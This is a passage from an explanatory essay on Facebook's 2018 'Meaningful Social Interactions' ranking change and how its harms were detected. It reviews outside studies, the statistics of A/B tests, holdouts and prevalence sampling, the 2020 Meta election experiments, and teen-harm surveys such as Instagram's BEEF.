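The summer surveys were the first sign of trouble after launch, and the November 2018 memo was the first dated warning about negativity. The first targeted fix with evidence behind it came in spring 2020, about 17 months after the memo. If the little-documented demotion of April 2019 counts as the first fix, the gap was five months. The angry reaction kept some value in the ranking for 22 months after the memo.

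The public found out last, through the Wall Street Journal's article, which came 34 months after the November memo and about 17 months after the first targeted fix. The article was the third that week in a series on Facebook (Columbia Journalism Review, *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook*, 16 September 2021). Earlier in 2021, according to Just Security, Facebook was still presenting the change to investors as a way to minimise divisive content. After the article, the public still had only journalists' accounts of most of the documents. The full report on political parties did not appear until October 2022, when the technology site Gizmodo posted it with redactions, three and a half years after Facebook's researchers wrote it.

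Facebook detected the problem through its own monitoring. Surveys showed dissatisfaction within months, and a researcher had linked hostility to traffic by the end of the first year. The longest delays came after detection, when executives had to choose between fixing the problem and protecting a metric they had told everyone to raise.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook responded to the Journal's report in a statement that Fox Business quoted at length in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company said the goal was to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions, "particularly conversations, between family and friends". It continued: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." It said research showed that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook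 existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. It added that it was still making changes in line with this goal, such as new tests to reduce political content.

In the article that Stars and Stripes republished, Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever also argued that Facebook is not the chief cause of polarization, because polarization isn't rising everywhere Facebook is popular. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to track them down. Zuckerberg said it was "deeply illogical" to think the company would promote anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts.

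Most of this answers the accusation that MSI was to blame for the world's divisions, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim. They had said that MSI rewarded hostile posts and encouraged publishers and parties to make more of them, which could be true even in a country where polarization was falling for other reasons. Backstrom comes closest to addressing this claim, and largely concedes it.

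In February 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified as an expert in New Mexico's case against Meta. He said the company used "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that the term misled users (Hughes, 2026, *For Meta, ‘meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*). The formula's history gives this some support, since Facebook adopted it partly to reverse a fall in engagement. But the company also asked 69,000 people what they found meaningful, so the name had some basis.

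Jurors in other trials saw internal messages about later ranking systems. In Los Angeles that month, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors an exchange in which Meta insiders called the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. MLex (2026) describes chats from 2023, shown to another jury in August, that appear to contain the same remarks. The chats show how at least one employee saw ranking five years after the MSI launch, but they are weak evidence about the 2018 formula.

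### Did the change cause the anger?

Facebook's documents are good evidence of what its staff believed and when, but weaker evidence that MSI made the platform angrier than it would otherwise have been. Haugen chose which documents to copy and reporters chose which to quote, so studies that found no harm may have attracted less attention. The parties were explaining their own conduct. Nobody has published a comparison with the feed as it would have developed without MSI. An ordinary A/B test could not have supplied one, because a publisher that turns to outrage sends the same posts to both groups of users.

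Angry reactions were also increasing before MSI launched, and MSI cannot have caused that earlier rise. Pew Research Center examined 360,173 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress between February 2016 and July 2017 and found that the use of angry reactions rose by 385%, while the use of love reactions rose by 169%. Some growth was inevitable because the reactions were new in February 2016, but angry reactions grew fastest. Ranking may still have contributed, since Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017.

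The angry emoji has perhaps received too much blame. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Washington Post's headline for singling out anger when all five new reactions had the same weight. Users clicked love about 11 billion times a week and angry 429 million times, according to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite. At equal weights, love therefore contributed about 26 times as many points as anger. Comments probably helped hostile posts more than angry reactions did, since each comment could count six times as much as a reaction.

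Independent evidence supports that mechanism. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) finds a strong U-shape in comments on news, with more comments towards the political extremes than in the middle. Given this pattern, raising the weight of comments makes polarized news more visible even if nobody changes what they write or publish.

Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics, treated the launch of MSI as a natural experiment in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*. He used Meta's data on how Americans of different political leanings engaged with news from 2017 to 2019. He measured how much the update increased homophily, the tendency of users to get posts from people with similar views, and how engagement changed with it. Unreliable articles had drawn more engagement than reliable ones by a stable margin for months, and the margin jumped when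 Facebook launched MSI. Shaw estimates that for each 1% rise in homophily, this margin grew by 0.41% and users' preference for engaging with news from their own side grew by 0.46%. He also found a small rise in the divisiveness of shared articles, but a language model estimated the divisiveness scores, and he advises more caution about them.

The timing of the jump is the best public evidence that MSI changed which news did well. Shaw's explanation for the jump is less certain, because his method assumes that the update affected news only through homophily. Facebook was also rewarding comments and reshares more heavily, which could have helped divisive articles directly. An engineer trying to fix the problem would need to know whether homophily or these heavier rewards caused it.

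In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, the political scientists Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) later found a large shift when they compared posts by local branches of the two main US parties. In an interview for Kissell's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), they gave these totals for shares of the parties' posts.

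| Period | Local Republican parties | Local Democratic parties |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| January–June 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Republican posts rose about elevenfold and shares of Democratic posts 3.6-fold, although Democrats posted more often. A statistical model dated the shift to autumn 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* notes that the researchers found no such shift on Twitter, which makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

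Meta called the finding "implausible". It said MSI had reduced public content such as parties' posts, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first point has some merit, because shares rose steeply for both parties and a general cut in public content should have lowered them. The break also came about eight months after MSI launched. A later adjustment could explain the delay, and Facebook did alter the MSI measure in mid-2018, but the researchers had no list of changes to check. Reuning said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

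Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) cover a longer period in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts from a sample of those sources, covering 2012 to 2023. They used the trend before January 2018 to predict the political share of posts without MSI. The actual share was 15.5% above the prediction in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. The number of political posts hardly changed, so non-political posts must have become scarcer.

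Zaman and colleagues' data record what pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. The result therefore fits better with non-political pages losing their audience and posting less than with the researchers' suggestion that MSI filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. The researchers also warn that other events, including elections and the pandemic, may have affected the results for the later years.

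Their method counts posts, so it can miss a drastic change in what users see. They found that Facebook's demotion of political content from February 2021 reduced the number of political posts by only about half a per cent and left their share unchanged. But news publishers kept posting throughout the 78% fall in reactions that Talaga and colleagues measured, and a count of posts barely reflects a fall of that kind.

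## Controlled experiments and what they miss

A/B tests like the ones Facebook ran before its 2018 change can separate the effects of a new ranking from those of other events, which was difficult in the outside studies of that change. An election or a pandemic affects people on both the old and new rankings, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

A platform might try new ranking weights on a random 1% of users for two weeks, then compare those users' average comments, time spent or reports of abusive posts with everyone else's. If the new weights do better by more than chance would explain, engineers move more users onto them in steps, known as a ramp-up, until everyone has them.

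The comparison is only reliable if treating one user does not affect another. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It often fails on a social network, where users write posts for each other and their clicks train the same models. The effect of treated users on untreated ones is called interference, and an ordinary A/B test cannot detect it.

### What a small test measures

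A simple formula shows the problem:

outcome = baseline + a × (1 for a treated user, 0 for an untreated one) + b × (share of all users treated)

Here a is the effect of the change on the person who gets it, and b is the effect that reaches everyone once the change is widespread. In a test on 1% of users, both groups receive 1% of b. That 1% cancels out when the platform subtracts one group's average from the other's, so the test measures a. A full launch changes everyone's outcome by a + b.

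Publishers are a likely source of b. A newspaper or a political party has little reason to rewrite its posts when a test affects only 1% of its followers. After a launch it does, and its new posts reach everybody. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's algorithm for its negative turn is one example.

Suppose users see an average of 10 hostile posts a week. With new weights, each treated user sees one fewer, so a is −1. But the weights also reward publishers for hostility. Once all users have the new weights, publishers add four hostile posts a week to every user's feed, so b is +4.

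| Share of users on the new weights | Hostile posts per treated user | Hostile posts per untreated user | Difference | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1% | 9.04 | 10.04 | −1 | 10.03 |
| 50% | 11 | 12 | −1 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 12.96 | 13.96 | −1 | 12.97 |
| 100% | 13 | – | – | 13 |

The test shows one fewer hostile post at every stage, but the launch adds three. Real publishers would not respond in proportion to the share of users treated, although the formula assumes they do. They would probably ignore a 1% test and change their posts in the months after launch, when the test is over.

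The average over all users does rise in the table. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, propose a check based on this pattern. If overall performance gets worse as a platform moves users to the version that looks better, the test has probably picked the wrong version. They developed the check for algorithms that learn from each other's data, but it would work in this example too. It only works if the interference appears during the ramp-up, and publishers may react too slowly for that. Elections and seasons can also change an average over all users, a problem that random assignment was meant to solve.

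### Interference inside real platforms

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) reports an experiment from a global recommender system in which shared training data caused interference. As Li and colleagues describe it, the treated users got more recently published content and consumed more of it. Users in the control group then began to consume more of it too, although nobody had changed their algorithm, because both algorithms were training on the same data and the control algorithm learned from the treated users' clicks. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to one group or the other, so sharing between friends is unlikely to explain much of the effect. In a system that trains online, such as ByteDance's Monolith, the effect could begin within minutes.

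Competition for space can distort an experiment's results more. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. The standard version of the test applied the new algorithm to half of the creators and compared their results with those of the other half. The treated creators' videos took 56% of the views, partly at the expense of the untreated creators' videos.

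Zhan and colleagues split viewers and creators into three separate markets, so that viewers saw promoted videos only from creators in their own market. One market hosted the standard test. Another ran entirely on the new algorithm and the third entirely on the old one, and comparing these two gave a benchmark for the standard test. The experiment lasted eight days and covered about a million videos. On one of three measures of engagement, the standard test showed a significant gain, but the benchmark showed a significant loss. On another, the standard test showed a gain and the benchmark showed no effect. Outsiders cannot judge how much the loss mattered to viewers, because the company keeps the definitions of these measures confidential. Still, a platform relying on the standard test could have launched the worse algorithm.

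Interference can also hide a benefit. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format at the gaming company Roblox. Tests before launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. One likely reason is that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format once it was live. In the formula above, a was close to zero and b was positive. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and do not explain how they ruled out other causes after the launch, so the Roblox case is weaker evidence than the Weixin experiment.

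Separate markets change the product, even though they would seem to solve the problem. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by running the same ranking in every group and varying only how many creators each could draw on. For a fixed 10% of viewers, cutting the pool from 70% of creators to 10% reduced the time those viewers spent on new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was at most about a tenth as large. A platform that used this design to test a change for harm would have to account for the harm the design itself causes.

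Even an experiment with separate markets would have to run long enough for publishers to change their habits. Eight days might be enough for a video creator to notice a fall in views, but a political party is unlikely to rethink its campaign in that time. A feed of friends' posts is harder to divide, because some friends would end up in different markets.

### What a holdout group adds

Keeping some users off changes for years gives slow effects time to appear and lets a company measure many changes together. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests and keep a holdout group out of all of them to find their combined effect. A hundred launches that each look harmless could add up to a noticeably worse feed, and separate two-week tests might never show it.

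Twitter created one of the best-documented holdout groups in 2016, when it began to rank its home timeline with machine learning. It kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

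They calculated an amplification ratio for posts by elected politicians:

amplification = (share of the ranked group that saw the posts ÷ share of the holdout group that saw them) − 1

A ratio of 0% means that ranking did not change the posts' reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. Between April and August 2020, the ratio in Canada was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right had the higher ratio in six of the seven countries studied, and the difference in Germany was not significant. But when Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician, they found no significant link between that ratio and the politician's party. They explain that politicians' audiences overlap, so a party's combined reach can grow differently from its members' individual reach.

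A holdout like this is useful when a feed changes without version numbers, because the rule for the comparison group stays the same. Twitter could have calculated the ratio every month and noticed when a ranking change moved it, even if nobody had kept a list of changes. A single figure for 2020 cannot show when the ratio moved. Huszár and colleagues note that the ranking changed over the years, and that Twitter had used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking.

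The holdout also did not preserve the Twitter of 2015. Its members followed people who had the ranked timeline, and saw what they shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. If politicians wrote angrier posts because ranking favored such posts, both groups received them. In the invented example above, the row for 99% describes a holdout of 1%. Its members see 13.96 hostile posts a week, compared with 12.96 for everyone else, so the new weights look like an improvement years after they have made the whole platform worse. A holdout can therefore reveal an a that takes time to appear, but most of b affects both groups and does not show up in the comparison.

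Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google isolated one slow effect, the change in users' own habits. They wanted to know whether people who see many poor search ads learn to ignore ads. A long A/B test alone was not enough, because the number of ads on the page also affects how treated users click. The researchers therefore followed the test with a period in which both groups got the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what users had learned during the treatment.

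A study could last three months, and waiting for it to end was inconvenient, so the researchers added a way to track users' learning along the way. Each day they gave the treatment to a new random set of users who had otherwise been on the normal system, and compared them with users who had been on the treatment for weeks. Both groups received the same treatment that day, so the difference in their behavior measured habit.

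Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported the opposite policy, since more ads bring in more money at first. A social network could use the same method to find out whether months of quarrelsome posts make people quarrel more. But Hohnhold and colleagues warn that an experiment on users is not suited to measuring how advertisers and publishers react, and those reactions were the main worry about Facebook's 2018 change.

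### The 2020 election experiment

The public knows about most platform experiments only through leaks or papers by the company's own staff. But in 2020 Meta let outside academics run several on Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023), the academics chose the questions and had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy, or feasibility reasons. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

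One of the experiments tested what would happen without ranking. Guess and colleagues published it in *Science* in July 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* American adults joined through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the normal ranked feed. Participants answered up to five surveys.

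Iyer reports that the chronological feed reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% of the Facebook feed to 48.1%, and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Participants spent much less time on both platforms. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so turning ranking off raised that share by about 69%.

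The surveys showed no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or participation, including voter turnout. In the abstract, the researchers concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as rising polarization. Iyer notes that they gave several reasons for caution, including that three months may have been too short and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared.

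Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that these problems rule out drawing conclusions about society from the experiment. They compare the experiment to a test on an electricity grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that high demand never causes blackouts. If they raise demand at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the untreated substations, so the two groups again show no difference.

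They also object to measuring an effect by removing its supposed cause. Long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stop for a week will not forget the language, but this does not mean that Duolingo taught them nothing. Someone whose political views hardened over ten years on Facebook may likewise keep them after three months on a different feed. This is a good reason not to read the survey results as proof that ranking is harmless, but it is not evidence of harm, and it does not undermine the finding that the two feeds contained different posts.

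### Sixty-three changes to the control group

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment behind that finding. The changes were temporary and meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Meta was therefore altering the control group's feed while the study ran, and the public still does not know the exact timing or effect of most of the changes.

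Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links to more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues found. They also argued that readers might wrongly assume Facebook's usual ranking limited misinformation equally well.

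Guess and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, acknowledging that the results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used". The random assignment was sound, so the 40.9% still comes from a fair comparison of the two feeds that people actually had in those months. But readers could not tell from the caveat that the ranked feed had changed partway through, or that Meta had designed the changes to affect one of the outcomes under study.

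A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed was 0.591 times the share in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole study, the ratio without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78. The ranked feed's share would then have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41% lower.

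This calculation illustrates an upper bound on the correction rather than estimating the true figure, because it attributes the entire fall to the emergency changes and assumes that they did not affect the chronological feed. It also applies the fall to the whole experiment, although only 51 of the 91 days were on or after 3 November. If the 24% fall applied only to those days, and people saw similar amounts of content each day, the ranked feed without the emergency changes would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

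The two studies also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with repeated reports of misinformation against them. However, if election falsehoods surged in November, the emergency changes may have had a larger effect than the 24% fall suggests. Even so, on these calculations the ranked feed would have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, though by a smaller margin.

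Science published the criticism as a letter, with an editorial called "Context matters in social media". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors felt the original paper's conclusions needed a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide.

Guess and colleagues registered their plan before the experiment began, which prevents researchers from changing their hypotheses to fit the results. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed during the study. Bagchi and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this, and the violence that followed the 2020 election suggests that Meta had other reasons to act. With a dated log of ranking changes, the researchers could at least have compared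 the weeks before and after each change.

### A feed without reshares

A companion experiment kept the ranking but removed all reshared posts. In 2019, Facebook staff had proposed limiting distant reshares, so the experiment resembled a change the company had considered. Meta showed an invitation to the study to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part.

According to Iyer's summary, removing reshares had a large effect on the feed. The proportion of posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups and pages replaced them. Participants saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, while posts from politically moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2%. The group without reshares spent slightly less time on Facebook than the control group did, at 64% more than the average American user compared with 73% more.

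Polarization again showed no significant change. Some evidence suggested that people without reshares knew less about the news, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole. Reshares evidently carried useful news as well as rubbish, so removing them would reduce both.

The result supports the staff's claim that reshares helped untrustworthy material spread, but it cannot settle their larger worry about publishers' incentives. During the experiment, many millions of people could still reshare posts, so publishers had good reason to keep making posts that people would reshare. If Facebook had removed reshares for everyone, some publishers might have stopped trying to provoke outrage, or found another way to exploit the ranking.

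### How long a result stays true

If Facebook repeated the 2020 experiment now, it could get a different result because it would be testing a different feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that the 2020 results might not replicate, citing a 2019 article by the political scientist Kevin Munger. They use the term "temporal validity" for the extent to which a finding from one time still holds at a later one.

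Munger's working paper *Knowledge Decays* treats the problem as one of external validity, the question of whether a result applies outside the setting of the study. Researchers can often apply a finding from one town to another if they know how the towns differ, but they can't do the same for the future because nobody has observed it yet. Munger argues that this is a minor source of error in most social science but a major one in studies of online behaviour, which changes much faster.

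Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* uses the 2020 election studies as its example. After the experiments, pressure from TikTok led Instagram to move heavily towards algorithmic recommendations, so a paper published in 2023 described Instagram as it used to be. Facebook changed too. Talaga and colleagues measured a fall in reactions to news that began in 2021, so a 2020 estimate of how much news the ranked feed contained is weak evidence about the feed of 2024.

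*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to Munger, offers a way to keep using some findings. People trust that a light switch will work tomorrow because they understand the mechanism and know it stays the same. By that reasoning, a finding about a feed is safer to reuse if researchers know what caused it. Reshares are likely to spread posts beyond their original audience on any platform that has them. But the 40.9% figure depended on the ranking rules of autumn 2020, some of which Meta soon withdrew, so nobody should expect it to hold now.

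Monitors therefore need to repeat experiments, and an experiment's date matters as much as its sample size. The 2020 studies took almost three years to reach print. Researchers can use results that late to design the next study, but not to warn people about the feed they are using.

### Experiments without the platform

Researchers can run some experiments without a company's permission. A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer installs, can reorder a feed after the platform sends it but before the volunteer sees it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such studies. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used this approach to change how prominently posts expressing hostility between political parties appeared, and found that it altered how people felt about the opposing party. The 2020 studies found no such effect from switching to a chronological feed or removing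 reshares. The results may differ because reordering posts by their hostility is a more direct intervention than removing a whole type of post.

Volunteers for such a study still have to consent and install the extension, so they may not resemble ordinary users. The extension can only rearrange what the platform delivers, and it does not work inside a phone app. But it can record each post's original position, so researchers would have evidence if the platform changed its ranking halfway through the study. Outsiders lacked such evidence in the 2020 experiment.

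PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the newest independent experiment found this effect. Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and her colleagues ran the experiment without X's involvement. They suspected that earlier studies had found no effect from switching an algorithm off because the first exposure has a lasting effect on behaviour. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar argument with their Duolingo example. If they are right, a fair test has to switch ranking on for people who have not been using it, as well as off for people who have.

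The finding also fits the Twitter holdout, where ranking gave the mainstream right more reach in most countries. However, the ranking had changed many times since 2020 and the company had changed hands, so the two studies did not test the same system. The new experiment also changed the feed only for its participants, so it cannot show how politicians and news outlets would have posted, or what users would have come to believe, if X had switched everyone to a chronological feed.

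## Measuring harm by exposure rates and user surveys

In the invented example, a holdout group could not reveal the extra hostile posts, because they reached everyone. A platform could have caught the rise by measuring how many hostile posts people saw before and after the launch. The standard method is to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to a given kind of harmful content.

Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Prevalence is based on views, so posts that many people see count for more. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes.

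### From a sample of views to an error margin

The platform logs every view and draws a random sample from the log. Reviewers check each sampled post against the written policy and label it as violating or not. The platform then divides:

prevalence = violating views in the sample ÷ all views in the sample

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs an error margin. The usual 95% margin is:

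error margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the prevalence and n is the number of views labelled. Suppose users encounter a harm in 5 of every 10,000 views.

| Views labelled | Violating views expected | Estimate per 10,000 views, with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 3.6 to 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 4.6 to 5.4 |

A 20% rise would take the harm from 5 views in 10,000 to 6. To detect it, the platform must compare two samples, each with its own error. If it wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs:

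labels per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0005 and p₂ = 0.0006, this comes to about 860,000 labels in each period, or 123,000 a day when comparing one week with the next. Detecting the same 20% rise in a harm found in 5 of every 100 views would take only about 8,100 labels per period, but many of the worst harms are rare.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has found ways to cut the cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples more heavily from posts that its safety models consider risky, then corrects for this by weighting, so that a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Sampling this way put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample. A language model does most of the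 labelling, and people check some of its work. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest says it can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the prevalence figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how rare these harms are.

Labeling more views does not correct errors in the labels. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of violating views but also flag one harmless view in every 1,000. If 5 in every 10,000 views were violating, reviewers would report about 14.5 per 10,000, of which 4.5 would be real violations and 10 would be false alarms. If the true figure rose by 20%, to 6, the reported figure would rise by only 6%, to 15.4. Dobi and colleagues therefore put more effort into avoiding false alarms than into catching every violation.

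### Why retraining does not break the measure

A prevalence sample comes from what users saw, regardless of which model selected it. Even if ByteDance updated a recommender every minute, this month's figure could still be compared with last month's without a version number or an old snapshot of the model.

Pinterest's method depends partly on safety models that also change, so Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in one of them. The error margin grew by 63%, but the estimate shifted by less than 0.3%.

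The definition of a violation can change too, and so can the people or software applying it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half in the last quarter of 2025 because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow. In its log of reporting changes, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, Google attributes a slight rise in early 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content, so viewers could have been watching the same videos as before.

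A looser policy lowers measured prevalence. Meta announced steps to allow more speech in January 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problems. Users' feeds could still have changed, because posts that Meta had stopped prohibiting no longer counted.

Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. An unannounced update to the labelling model could then look like a change in the feed. Pinterest guards against this by keeping the same model version where it can, testing each new version on posts that experts have labelled, and relabelling old samples when a policy changes.

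### The published figures

Facebook and Instagram publish prevalence separately for each type of violation. These are some of the figures, in views per 10,000.

| Type of content | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 22–27 (early 2018) | 15–16 (late 2025) |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 10–11 (2020) | 5 (2021) |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 14–15 (third quarter of 2021) | 8 (third quarter of 2022) |
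| Adult nudity, Instagram | 6–7 (third quarter of 2025) | 9–11 (fourth quarter of 2025) |

Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric and cited the fall in hate speech as evidence that its efforts were working. The longer comparison for violent content is less informative because the figure was 19–20 as recently as the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the subsequent drop to adjustments in its detection technology.

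YouTube publishes a single figure, the violative view rate, for all its rules except those on spam. YouTube (2021) gave the first public value as 0.16–0.18% of views, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. The company had been measuring the rate since 2017 but didn't publish it until about four years later, after most of the decline.

The accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated its figures fairly, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). EY assessed how Meta collected, moved and added up its data, and judged the results against Meta's own criteria. Such an audit can reveal errors in the figures, but it cannot show whether the criteria cover the harms that matter to users.

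An expert group had already asked Facebook for more detail in 2019, including prevalence for particular parts of the world. A surge of hate speech in a small country would barely change a global average. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook agreed to some of the group's recommendations and rejected a few as unworkable.

### What a low figure can hide

A global average also doesn't show how harm is spread among people. If a million users each see 2,000 posts a week and the prevalence is 5 in 10,000, together they see harmful posts a million times that week. The prevalence is the same whether each user sees one harmful post or 1% of users see 100 each and the rest see none. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring "user reach", the share of daily users who see at least one violating post, but leave the details to future work.

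Prevalence also leaves out anything the rules do not prohibit. Posts that make a teenager feel ugly usually break no rule, and neither does a feed that keeps her awake until 3 a.m. Even prohibited harms can be hard to count. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta's bullying figure covers only cases it can identify without a user report. Reviewers may not recognise an insult that depends on something that happened at school. Prevalence does not cover private messages either, because it is a share of views of posts.

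### Asking people what happened to them

Surveys can cover all of these. In the summer of 2021, Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Each person answered questions on five of the 22, chosen at random, and said whether each had happened in the last seven days, earlier or never. The slides on the survey (Instagram, 2024) became public as a court exhibit.

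Each respondent answered questions on five of the 22 bad experiences, and 51.6% reported having at least one of their five in the past week. The list included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so this figure is not a rate of serious harm. It also understates how many people had at least one of the 22, since nobody answered questions on all of them.

The answers about specific harms are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, and 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys said they had been bullied. Meta put the prevalence of bullying on Instagram that summer at 5–6 views in 10,000.

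Private messages explain part of that gap. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in a direct message. Prevalence could fall to zero even if all of them still received those messages.

Instagram also used the survey to test whether its safety work helped, by asking the same questions of a holdout group that had not received the well-being changes made in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about their data. The other issues Instagram compared did not differ significantly between the groups, although the sample was large enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point. The changes may have had benefits too small to detect, or benefits that also reached the holdout group.

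Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The article concerned a 2021 survey in which 19% of users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing unwanted nudity. A Meta spokesman stressed that the figure came from what users said, not from a review of posts.

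Mosseri has a point about the exact percentages. People forget, and they may remember an incident from last month as one from last week. Only 67.5% of the BEEF respondents finished the survey, and those who gave up may have had different experiences. But an error that stays about the same matters less for monitoring, because it affects the figures both before and after a change. Facebook also learned from repeated surveys that many users thought their feeds had got worse after the 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions change.

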